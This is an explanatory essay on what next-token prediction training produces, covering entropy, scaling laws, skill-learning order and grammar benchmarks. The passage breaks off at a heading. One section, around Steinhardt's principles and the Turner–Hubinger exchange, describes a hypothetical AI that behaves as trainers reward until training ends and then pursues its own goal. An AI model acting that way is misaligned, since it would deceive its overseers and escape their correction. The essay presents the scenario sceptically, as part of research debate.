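# What kind of mind would next-token prediction alone produce?

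## What is a system trained to do when it only predicts the next token?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network over a very large body of human writing and repeatedly adjusting them so that the network gives more probability to whatever the writer put next. Rothschild (2024) writes in *Language and Thought* that observers might have expected such a network to pick up some grammar and stay roughly on topic, but that its jokes, mimicry of styles and complex reasoning shocked people inside and outside the field. Rothschild's examples include GPT-4, however, which OpenAI trained further by other methods, so they don't show how much of the ability comes from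 prediction. They also don't show what sort of cognition prediction alone would produce, and answering either question depends on exactly what the prediction task rewards.

### Tokens and prediction loss

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that a token covers four to five characters on average in the models studied. The network processes the text so far in a single run from input to output, called a forward pass. This pass has a fixed number of sequential steps and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The output is always this whole distribution, even when only one continuation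 makes sense.

Training compares the distribution with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token probability q, the loss at that position is −log₂ q, measured in bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, and one in a thousand costs about 10. Prediction loss is the average of these costs over all positions. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.)

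The weights start out random, so the first predictions are nearly useless. Training software takes a batch of passages, computes the loss at every position, and works backwards through the arithmetic to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. For example, if the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.5 and "tea" came next, the update pushes the score of "tea" up in proportion to the missing 0.5, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to the probability that token had received. Weights deeper in the network shift in directions that would have helped produce these changes in the scores.

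The training procedure does not explicitly target grammar, facts or reasoning. If a network learns any of them, it is because changing its weights in that direction lowered its average loss in predicting the next token.

### Entropy and divergence

Even the best possible predictor has a loss above zero, because a text can often continue in several ways. Suppose that after the words "She poured herself a cup of", human text continues with "tea" 70% of the time, "coffee" 20% and "water" 10%, and that a model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

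| Next token | True probability | Model's probability | Cost at the true probability (bits) | Cost at the model's probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | | 1.16 | 1.28 |

The model has a lower loss than the true distribution when the next token is "coffee" or "water", but a higher loss when it is "tea", which turns up more often. Its average loss is 1.28 bits. A model that gave the true probabilities would still average 1.16 bits, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.12 bits.

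The same split holds for any distribution. Write p(y) for the true probability of token y and q(y) for the model's. The expected loss is

L = Σ p(y) · log₂ (1/q(y))

Multiplying and dividing by p(y) inside the logarithm gives

L = Σ p(y) · log₂ (1/p(y)) + Σ p(y) · log₂ (p(y)/q(y))

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text at that point, which measures how uncertain the next token is and does not depend on the model. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the entropy averaged over all contexts the irreducible loss, and the averaged divergence the reducible loss.

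The task therefore rewards accurate probabilities, not just a correct best guess. A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each would have the same best guess as the model in the table, but its loss would be 2.01 bits.

Base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, are well calibrated. Tokens that they give a 70% probability appear about 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to improve 45 such models by correcting their probabilities after the fact, and no correction cut the loss by more than 0.34%, though these small gains don't rule out errors that the corrections couldn't express. Calibration is a weak property, however, because a predictor that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated. It would lack the information that the preceding text carries about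 the next token. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss is exactly the amount of this missing information, so when training lowers the loss of such a model further, the model is extracting something from the context that it previously missed.

### How much of English is unpredictable?

Nobody has a table of true probabilities for real text, so Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), used a person as the predictor, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. He reduced English to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers the figure to 4.03, and accounting for the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 3.32. Tables for long contexts did not exist, so Shannon had his subject read a text up to some point and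 guess the next letter until the guess was right, and he recorded how many guesses each letter took.

The passages came from one book, Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*. Shannon used 100 samples of fifteen letters each. He also ran a similar test in which the subject knew the 100 preceding letters. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. With 100 letters known, the subject guessed 80 of 100 letters correctly on the first try and another 7 on the second.

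Shannon used the number of guesses each letter took to set bounds on the entropy of the text. The list of these numbers contains the same information as the text, since an exact twin of the guesser could turn the numbers back into letters. Let r₁ be the share of letters that took one guess, r₂ the share that took two, and so on. The entropy per letter is at most Σ rᵢ log₂ (1/rᵢ). If the guesser always names letters in order of their true probability, it is also at least Σ i(rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. With 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per letter and the lower bound was 0.6.

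These figures are rough. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations persuaded him that the difference between human and ideal guessing did not matter. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, notes that Shannon's experiment had only one subject.

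Language models can be tested with the same game, and the calculation is simpler because a model gives probabilities, whereas a person gives only an order of guesses. The model's loss on a text is itself an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models over web pages and found losses within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. Shannon had read his data as levelling off at around that length, but the models' losses kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. The researchers had trained one of the four themselves, a 1.7-billion-parameter network, on prediction alone. Its loss was somewhat higher but followed the same pattern up to the limit of its shorter context. So text from pages back still carries information about the next word, and a predictor can lower its loss by using it.

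An upper bound does not show how low the loss can go. To estimate that floor, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took several families of base models, each containing networks of different sizes, and measured their losses on English web pages collected in August 2026. They then fitted curves that fall with size towards a common limit. The best-fitting limit was 0.317 nats per byte, or about 0.46 bits, and a byte is nearly always one character in English prose. Their range runs from 0.38 to 0.48 bits. They capped it at the lowest loss any model had already reached on the same text, because the floor cannot be higher than that. The largest models in one of the families, with 9.7 billion weights, averaged 0.64 bits per byte. On these figures, better prediction could still remove between 0.16 and 0.27 bits per byte of their loss, and the rest was due to the unpredictability of the text itself.

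The estimate is below Shannon's lower bound, but the two do not conflict, because Shannon's subject had only 100 letters of a printed book, while the models had up to 1,024 tokens of a web page, which is several thousand characters.

The kind of text matters at least as much. The 2026 paper *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* extrapolates the losses of particular models to ever longer contexts. For a single model, it estimates limits of 0.72 bits per character on web text, 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. These limits include the model's own errors, so they should be higher than the true entropy of each kind of text. Even so, the gap between poetry and the other two is too wide to give a single figure for the entropy of English.

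Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results, and some researchers doubt that it is far above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a different curve, whose limit is close to zero, and defends it by noting that a long enough context occurs only once in a dataset, so only one token ever follows it and the next token is certain. This is true of the dataset, but it doesn't show that the writer could have written nothing else, and a network that has memorised the recorded continuation will do no better on a new page. For "entropy of the text" to mean anything for new text, the true probabilities must describe what writers of that kind would produce in that situation. Nobody can observe those probabilities directly, but the decomposition holds whatever the floor is.

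### The perfect predictor and the finite network

Many arguments about prediction begin by asking what someone would need in order to predict a text as well as possible. The system they describe is a perfect predictor, one whose divergence is zero in every context. Real networks are not that. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a model's loss meets the entropy only with unlimited data and a sufficiently capable family of models. The usual formula for the shortfall is the Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model of 2022, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives as

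L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The term with N is the loss added because the network is finite, and the term with D is the loss added because the training data is finite. The original fit put E at 1.69 nats, about 2.4 bits, per token, a value that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still uses.

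Model size has a large effect on loss in practice. In the Pythia family of base models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.32 bits per byte at 14 million weights and 0.85 at 405 million.

A finite network also has limited time to compute each prediction. Suppose a page contains a long multiplication followed by its answer. Given the question, the digits of the answer are nearly certain, so a perfect predictor would have almost no loss on them. But a network that must produce each digit in one forward pass may have too few steps to calculate the answer, and will then spread its probability over several digits even though the information it needs is in the context. So if perfect prediction would require some ability, a system with that ability can reach a lower loss. Whether a given network acquires the ability depends on how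 much it would reduce the loss, how often it would help on the training text, and whether the network has an easier way to get most of the same reduction.

### Objective, system and sampled text

People use the phrase "next-token predictor" for three different things, and a good deal of argument about language models moves between them without notice.

The training objective is the loss formula. During training, it determines which changes to the weights are kept. Once training ends, nobody needs to compute it.

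The trained system is the set of weights and the computation they carry out. The objective constrains the output of that computation but puts very little constraint on how it works. A stored list of sums and a procedure for addition would give the same probabilities after "7 + 5 =", and so the same loss. They would differ only on a sum missing from the list. Researchers have to test a network on new cases or look inside it to find out which one it contains. Scott Alexander uses this distinction between objective and mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* to argue that an objective is not a description of a mind.

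People who use a model see sampled text. Software runs the network, draws one token at random from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. In the example above, sampling from a perfect predictor would produce "water" one time in ten. The network itself supplies only the distributions, and a researcher can use it without generating any text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, use a model only to score stories people have already written.

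Sampling also differs from next-token training in what the network is given to continue. Every context in training is human text, but during generation the context fills up with the model's own earlier tokens, including any odd ones it happened to draw. A false sentence in a sample is poor evidence about what the network represents, both for this reason and because human writing contains errors, fiction and lies, which an excellent predictor would reproduce at about the human rate.

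### Base models and post-training

To make an assistant, developers train a base model further. This post-training usually starts with instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* explains that the loss formula at this stage is the same as before, except that developers usually apply it only to the reply. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model's output is still a distribution over next tokens, but a token's probability no longer estimates how often a human writer would put it there.

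In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper describes installing the base version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and typing "who was the president in 1880". The model treated the words as the start of a sentence instead of answering them. It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history in the style of a textbook. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued that text too. Piper explains that in ordinary writing, a question is often not followed by its answer. A post-trained assistant given the same request attempted the poem.

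Piper concludes from this that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI systems comes from the work done after prediction training. One of her readers objected that tuned models are still next-token predictors and that almost all their information is in the base model. Her demonstration cannot settle this disagreement, because GPT-2 is, by her own account, a very weak text predictor, so the comparison changes the size and quality of the network as well as the kind of training. It also tests whether a model treats a question as a request, not whether it can supply the answer. Someone who wants a date or a name from a base model can write a passage in which the answer is the likely next token, such as "In 1880 the president of the United States was". A fairer comparison uses the base and tuned versions of the same model, as the *LLM literacy series*, a teaching page from the University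 of New Mexico, does with Ministral-3-8B. There, too, the base model continues the user's message as text, and the page explains that the model "isn't broken".

Benchmark scores for the leading systems of 2026 cannot show what prediction does alone, because Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have all been through instruction tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning. When one of them solves a hard problem, the base model may already have had the ability, or reinforcement learning may have created it or made an occasional success reliable. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the base model itself, ideally alongside its post-trained version. Such tests remain possible because several developers still publish base models, including large recent ones such as Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

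A pure predictor is shaped only by next-token prediction on human text, and some models labeled "base" don't meet that definition. Scheibner and colleagues note that Meta used the outputs of two larger models when it trained Llama 3.2 1B, so that network learned partly from other networks' predictions as well as from human text. Recent training data can also include text generated by earlier, post-trained models. The cleanest evidence comes from models whose training data is public, like OLMo 2 1B, or from networks that researchers have trained themselves. Those are mostly small, and a small network's failure at a task may reflect its size more than its training objective.

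## Which abilities lower prediction loss, and in what order should they appear?

Training favours whatever lowers prediction loss, so a simple way to forecast what later networks will be able to do is to ask whether an ability that today's networks lack would lower the loss. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) expects systems to keep acquiring abilities that nobody designed, because developers make them larger. In later essays he tried to work out which abilities these would be.

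### Steinhardt's two principles

In 2023 Steinhardt proposed two principles. First, an ability that would help lower a model's training loss will probably emerge at some point, even if current models show little of it. Second, as models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

Steinhardt compared the principle about loss with abilities that had already appeared. In-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's weights, lowers the loss because knowing what task a passage contains helps predict the rest of it. Arithmetic lowers it because the training text contains sums. Chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, fits less well. It makes small models worse at many problems and helps only very large ones. He explains this as a competition between heuristics.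 Small models make so many mistakes in the intermediate steps that answering at once works better, and the longer method works better only once models become reliable enough.

These examples illustrate the principles but don't test them, since Steinhardt already knew about the abilities. In the chain-of-thought case, people rather than the network switched heuristics, by learning to ask for written reasoning. He acknowledges this, and adds that a network can make a similar switch internally when a new feature of the text becomes more predictive than the one it had relied on. He mainly applied the principles to deception and planning. He expects prediction training to favour planning because people plan much of what they write.

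This style of argument relies on a thought experiment in which the system optimises perfectly. Suppose a system always chooses the actions that maximise its own reward, now and in future, while its trainers adjust it after each action towards a different reward. If it pursued its own reward during training, the trainers would change it, and it would collect less of that reward later. Its best policy is therefore to do exactly what the trainers reward until training ends, and then pursue its own reward.

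Steinhardt calls the assumption unrealistic and thinks the story is unlikely as written. One of his reasons, which applies well beyond this story, is that the deceptive system and a system whose own reward matches the trainers' both reach the lowest possible training loss. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions more readily than others.

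The system in this story is an agent trained on rewards. The equivalent idealisation for next-token prediction is the perfect predictor. Reasoning from it has the same two weaknesses, because the assumption is unrealistic and the loss doesn't determine how the system makes its predictions.

### How much is an ability worth?

We can't tell from the principle about loss how much an ability must lower the loss before training produces it, but we can roughly estimate how much an ability does lower it. If an ability raises the probability of the correct next token from q₀ to q₁, it lowers the loss on that token by log₂ (q₁/q₀) bits. Multiplying this by the share of tokens to which the ability applies gives the reduction in average loss. The numbers in this table are invented, and only their rough sizes matter.

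| Ability | Probability without it | Probability with it | Bits saved per use | Used once in | Bits saved per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 20 tokens | 0.05 |
| A rare fact | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 100,000 tokens | 0.00005 |
| A multi-step inference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000003 |

The fact saves over five times as many bits per use as verb agreement does. But the network needs it so seldom that agreement is worth about 900 times as much overall. (The table counts only the occasions when the favoured token does come next. If the new probabilities are accurate, the other token sometimes comes instead, and including those occasions lowers the savings by 7% to 29% without changing their order.)

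By this reasoning, a network should learn common grammatical patterns early, then widely repeated facts, then rarer facts, and finally inferences that few passages call for. Each step should also require more training data and a larger network. Ten million tokens would contain about 100 uses of the fact and 10 of the inference, which may be too few to learn either. The 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models would contain about 3 million uses of the fact and 300,000 of the inference. Even with enough data, a small network may need all its weights for frequent patterns, in which case it could store the fact only by losing something that lowers the loss more.

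A typical loss is around three bits per token, so learning the inference lowers it by only about a millionth, too little to notice in the average. But predicting text requires a great many rare abilities. Roughly 15,000 abilities that each save this much would together save as much as verb agreement, and once a network has learned the common patterns, most further reductions in loss come from learning rare ones.

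The result also depends on what counts as one ability. Suppose a single general procedure handled a thousand kinds of inference, each as rare as the one in the table. The network would use it once in a thousand tokens, saving about 0.003 bits per token, or 60 times as much as the rare fact saves. A reusable method therefore lowers loss far more than any one of its uses does. This is a reason to expect some general reasoning from next-token prediction, though it doesn't show that a network can find a method that general.

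### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar accounting to explain why average loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and their training data grow, while particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. They propose that prediction breaks down into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Retrieving a fact might be one, and carrying out an algorithm another. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and well-trained networks acquire the most useful quanta first.

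They also assume that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, with the most used quantum at rank 1, the share of tokens that depend on it is

p(k) ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.4, text calls on the tenth quantum about a twenty-fifth as often as on the first.

Suppose now that a network has learned the first n quanta. Its loss is a on tokens whose quantum it has, and a higher value b on all the others. Its average loss is then a, plus the difference between b and a multiplied by the combined frequency of everything it lacks:

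L(n) = a + (b − a) · Σ p(k), summed over all k greater than n

For a power law, that sum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, so the loss above a also falls as a power of n. The curve looks smooth because it averages over many small, sudden improvements.

Two assumptions connect this to size and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number of quanta learned is proportional to the total number of weights N, and the excess loss falls as 1/N^α. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, it can learn only the quanta that appear at least that often in its D training tokens, and the excess loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)). These have the same form as the size and data terms in the Chinchilla law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits and points out that repeated passes over one corpus do not create new rare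 skills. On this view, a larger network helps less when its training text has few examples of the skills it still lacks.

In the basic version of the theory, every quantum lowers loss by the same amount each time it is used, so frequency alone sets the order. Michaud and colleagues also found that several cases with unequal reductions still give a power law or something close to one. Their theory leads to the same forecasting method as the table, which is to estimate when networks will acquire a skill from how often it would help predict the training text.

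### Evidence from parity tasks and Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem built to satisfy their assumptions. The network received a string of 100 random bits and a signal specifying which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask had its own three bits, and the network had to determine whether their sum was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

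Halving a subtask's frequency made it take about 1.75 times as long to learn. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, it would have taken twice as long.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also measures the losses of the Pythia base models on about 10 million tokens they had not trained on. Across six models, average loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083. The fit leaves out a seventh model, the largest, because it did not fit the trend. In the quantization model, an exponent that small means that halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

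Loss on individual tokens fit the theory much less well. For some tokens it dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the more gradual improvement as many quanta contributing to a single prediction, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since the researchers had only one training run per size. A serious weakness of the theory is that loss curves alone will rarely count against it if any gradual curve can be the sum of enough hidden steps.

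Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed how each weight affected the loss, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many groups made sense. One contained different tokens that all continued a numerical sequence. If the theory holds, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. This agreement is weak support for the theory because the method is imprecise. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the parity problem the method returned about −1.1 when the true exponent was −1.4.

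Smooth loss curves are not strong evidence for quanta either, because other theories also predict them. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from statistics of language, starting with the way new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, without assuming a list of discrete skills. *Position* (2025) reports that Nam and colleagues predicted the scaling on the parity problem, where the skills are discrete by construction, using a simplified model with every skill built in from the start. That result supports the mathematics but does not show whether language has the same structure.

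Performance can jump suddenly even when the learning behind it was gradual. The networks in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built internal features that had no visible effect on their answers, then abruptly mastered the whole task. If language models also learn this way, they could have half acquired an ability before their performance shows much sign of it.

### Does frequency set the order?

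Later experiments support the idea that common skills come first, but they also show that a skill's frequency is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made fast progress on it only after it had finished learning the common one. The researchers attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns the computed slope of the loss into changes to the weights. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest version, a rare skill has only a weak effect on the weights throughout training. Some other optimisers partly ignore the overall size of the slope, so when a common skill no longer needs correcting, a rare one can dominate the updates. In the researchers' simplified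 mathematical model, learning time grew in proportion to rarity under plain gradient descent, but more slowly under Adam, the optimiser used on the parity tasks. The table's ratio of 900 to 1 therefore indicates something about the order in which skills appear, but not how many times longer the rarer one takes to learn.

The order also depends on how difficult each skill is. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive a rule in which a skill's priority equals its frequency divided by its difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. In their example, computing x⁸ may be very hard for a network to learn in one go, but a network that has learned to square a number only needs to square three times. In their experiments with parity tasks of equal complexity, the more frequent tasks generally came earlier,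 with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time (−1 would mean the order followed frequency exactly).

Minniti and colleagues also built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a simple "parent" task formed part of the answer to a "child" task. When child questions were only slightly more common than parent questions, networks learned the parents first. When child questions were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parent tasks. So networks can learn the same skills in a different order, and perhaps through different mechanisms, depending on how often each is needed in the data. They have not yet tested the rule on natural language.

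The best evidence from real language models on the order in which abilities appear comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 chain simple ones together, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then putting it in capitals. They tested successive snapshots of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, saved during prediction training and before any post-training. For each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

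Abilities appeared in a similar order across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came early, followed by changes of letter case, changes of word form, translation, and then many harder and combined tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It preceded one part in 19 cases and both in 3.

This fits the predicted progression from common patterns to rarer and more complex operations. However, the researchers did not count how often predicting the training text requires each skill, and most of the late tasks are harder as well as rarer, so the result does not show whether frequency or difficulty explains the order. A comparison of two models suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. Amber trained mainly on ordinary prose and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they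 learned the skills correlated at 0.87. Either the two mixtures require these skills at similar relative rates, or difficulty sets much of the order. The correlation between models also fell substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so failing the same tasks counted towards the correlation between two models.

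### Would gradient descent find the ability?

Steinhardt himself lists ways the forecast can fail. The loss may level off before the network acquires the ability, or other abilities may remove the same loss first. The network can also have too few sequential steps, as with the long multiplication described earlier. Its loss could get very near the entropy of the text through methods quite different from the one a forecaster had in mind.

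Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of whether trained systems would learn to deceive their trainers. He wrote that people often describe in words an algorithm that would do the task, think of another that would get a lower loss, and conclude that gradient descent pushes the model toward the second. He argued that training doesn't constrain the result so tightly. Gradient descent moves in small local steps and doesn't compare complete algorithms and keep the best one.

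Turner gave evidence that training does not always find the weights with the lowest loss. Developers often stop training well before the loss has stopped falling. And a small network that learns from a larger network's output probabilities can reach a much lower loss than the same small network trained in the ordinary way until it stops improving. He also knew of no theory precise enough to support confident claims about which algorithm a network will learn. The best bounds he knew of guaranteed an error of at most 2.7% on a simple image task where the actual error was 2%, which he thought was a real achievement but still too imprecise.

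Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that there is certainly strong pressure towards low loss, since that is the purpose of training. He did not claim that there is also pressure on a network to reason about its own training. In his view, training selects for a mixture of low loss and inductive bias, in unknown proportions. He thought one can still learn something by assuming that future models reach a certain loss and asking what kind of algorithm gets there most easily. Turner found this more reasonable than looking for the lowest loss, but said that hardly anyone who argues from loss does it. He also denied that anyone knows training to work by such a trade-off. Another participant suggested that Turner was really objecting to the leap from "loss tends to fall" to strong conclusions about deception, and Turner agreed that this was roughly one of his points.

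Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive systems started the discussion, uses "slack" to mean how far training lets a network fall short of the best possible performance. He adds that extra reasoning uses up resources the network could devote to the task. The same applies to a pure predictor, where acquiring an ability could raise the loss if it takes up weights or sequential steps that more frequent predictions need.

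Turner's objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. A network can learn verb agreement gradually, because matching the verb to the nearest noun is already right much of the time and each refinement helps a little more. A five-step inference may bring no gain until all five steps work, though gradient descent can sometimes learn such abilities anyway. In Michaud and colleagues' parity tasks, two of the three relevant bits give no information about the answer, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100, yet the networks found the right ones. But with ten relevant bits, there would be about 17 trillion ways. A network is more likely to learn a long inference if it has already learned most of the steps for other predictions, as suggested by the order in which Liu, Sun and colleagues' models usually learned simple and combined tasks.

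An experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows that a network can fail to learn a general method that it has the capacity to carry out. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to turn numerals into English number names. A ten-layer network trained on prediction loss alone correctly named 61.7% of held-out numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The same architecture reached 89.0% when they also trained its internal activity to match that of a network built around an explicit naming program. The training set was small and contained little evidence about such numbers, so a method that failed on them barely raised the training loss.

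Web text is far larger, but it may contain just as little evidence for a rare ability. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' figures imply a remaining gap of at least 0.16 bits per byte, which is more than 0.6 bits per token. That gap is large enough for about 200,000 missing abilities, each of which would lower loss as much as the multi-step inference in the table.

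## Does predicting text teach grammar?

Verb agreement is a good first test of what next-token prediction teaches, because matching the verb to the nearest noun usually works but not always. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the nearest noun is "cabinet", which would give "is". To predict "are", the network has to treat "to the cabinet" as a phrase describing the keys and ignore the noun inside it. Looking back a fixed number of words isn't enough, because a phrase of any length can separate a subject from its verb. Good prediction therefore depends on how words group together as well as on their order.

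### Subject–verb agreement

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used about 1.35 million examples of subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia to measure how often networks chose the wrong form of the verb. The networks were LSTMs, an older type that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. An LSTM trained to say whether the coming verb would be singular or plural was wrong 0.83% of the time. One given just the common nouns in each sentence was still wrong only 4.2% of the time. So in ordinary text, a predictor rarely needs more than the nouns to choose the right form.

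Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. It gave the wrong form the higher probability 6.78% of the time, a higher error rate than that of the network given only nouns. A much larger Google model, with about a billion weights, was wrong 28.5% of the time when one misleading noun came between subject and verb. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach agreement and that networks needed more direct training.

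Later work overturned that conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) describes experiments in which Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word. The LSTMs achieved high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Since the type of network and the objective were the same as in the earlier work, the earlier errors did not reveal a limit of next-word prediction itself.

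But high accuracy doesn't show how a network finds the subject. Even the LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained directly on agreement relied heavily on small words that signal structure. It was wrong 9.9% of the time when a relative clause containing a misleading noun began with a word such as "that", and 25% of the time when the clause omitted that word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

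### Minimal pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) covers more of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs in 12 categories. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

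The pairs are necessary because a sentence's probability depends on much more than its grammar. A correct sentence about a strange event can be less probable than an incorrect one about an ordinary event, and comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of this effect. But software generated the test sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that they often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. The test also requires only a choice between two sentences, which is easier than judging a single sentence without an alternative, as people can.

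### Training on a child-sized amount of text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models need hundreds of times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime to get impressive results. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants in its main tracks to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. The latest edition, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps these limits and adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

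In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare models from the challenge and related work. They cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Individual people score close to 90% on BLiMP.

| Model | Training task | BLiMP score, 10 million words | BLiMP score, 100 million words |
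|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Next token | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | Masked tokens | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | Masked tokens | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | Both | 71% or 81% | 86% |

(Bazin and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words.)

In masked training, the network fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so the highest scores in the table do not come from pure predictors. A masked model also won the 2025 challenge's main 10-million-word ranking, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The table doesn't prove that next-token prediction teaches grammar less well, because GPT-2 was a standard baseline, while ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT were winning entries designed for the competition. The best score for a pure predictor in the table is 75%, which is well above chance but well below a human score.

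The comparison with children is imprecise, as some differences favor the networks and others favor children. Most of these networks went through their text between 3 and 10 times, so a network limited to 100 million words can train on a billion, counting repeats. But a child also gets gestures, visible objects and people who respond, which the text lacks. Only 58% of the corpus for the second challenge was transcribed speech.

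### The poverty of the stimulus

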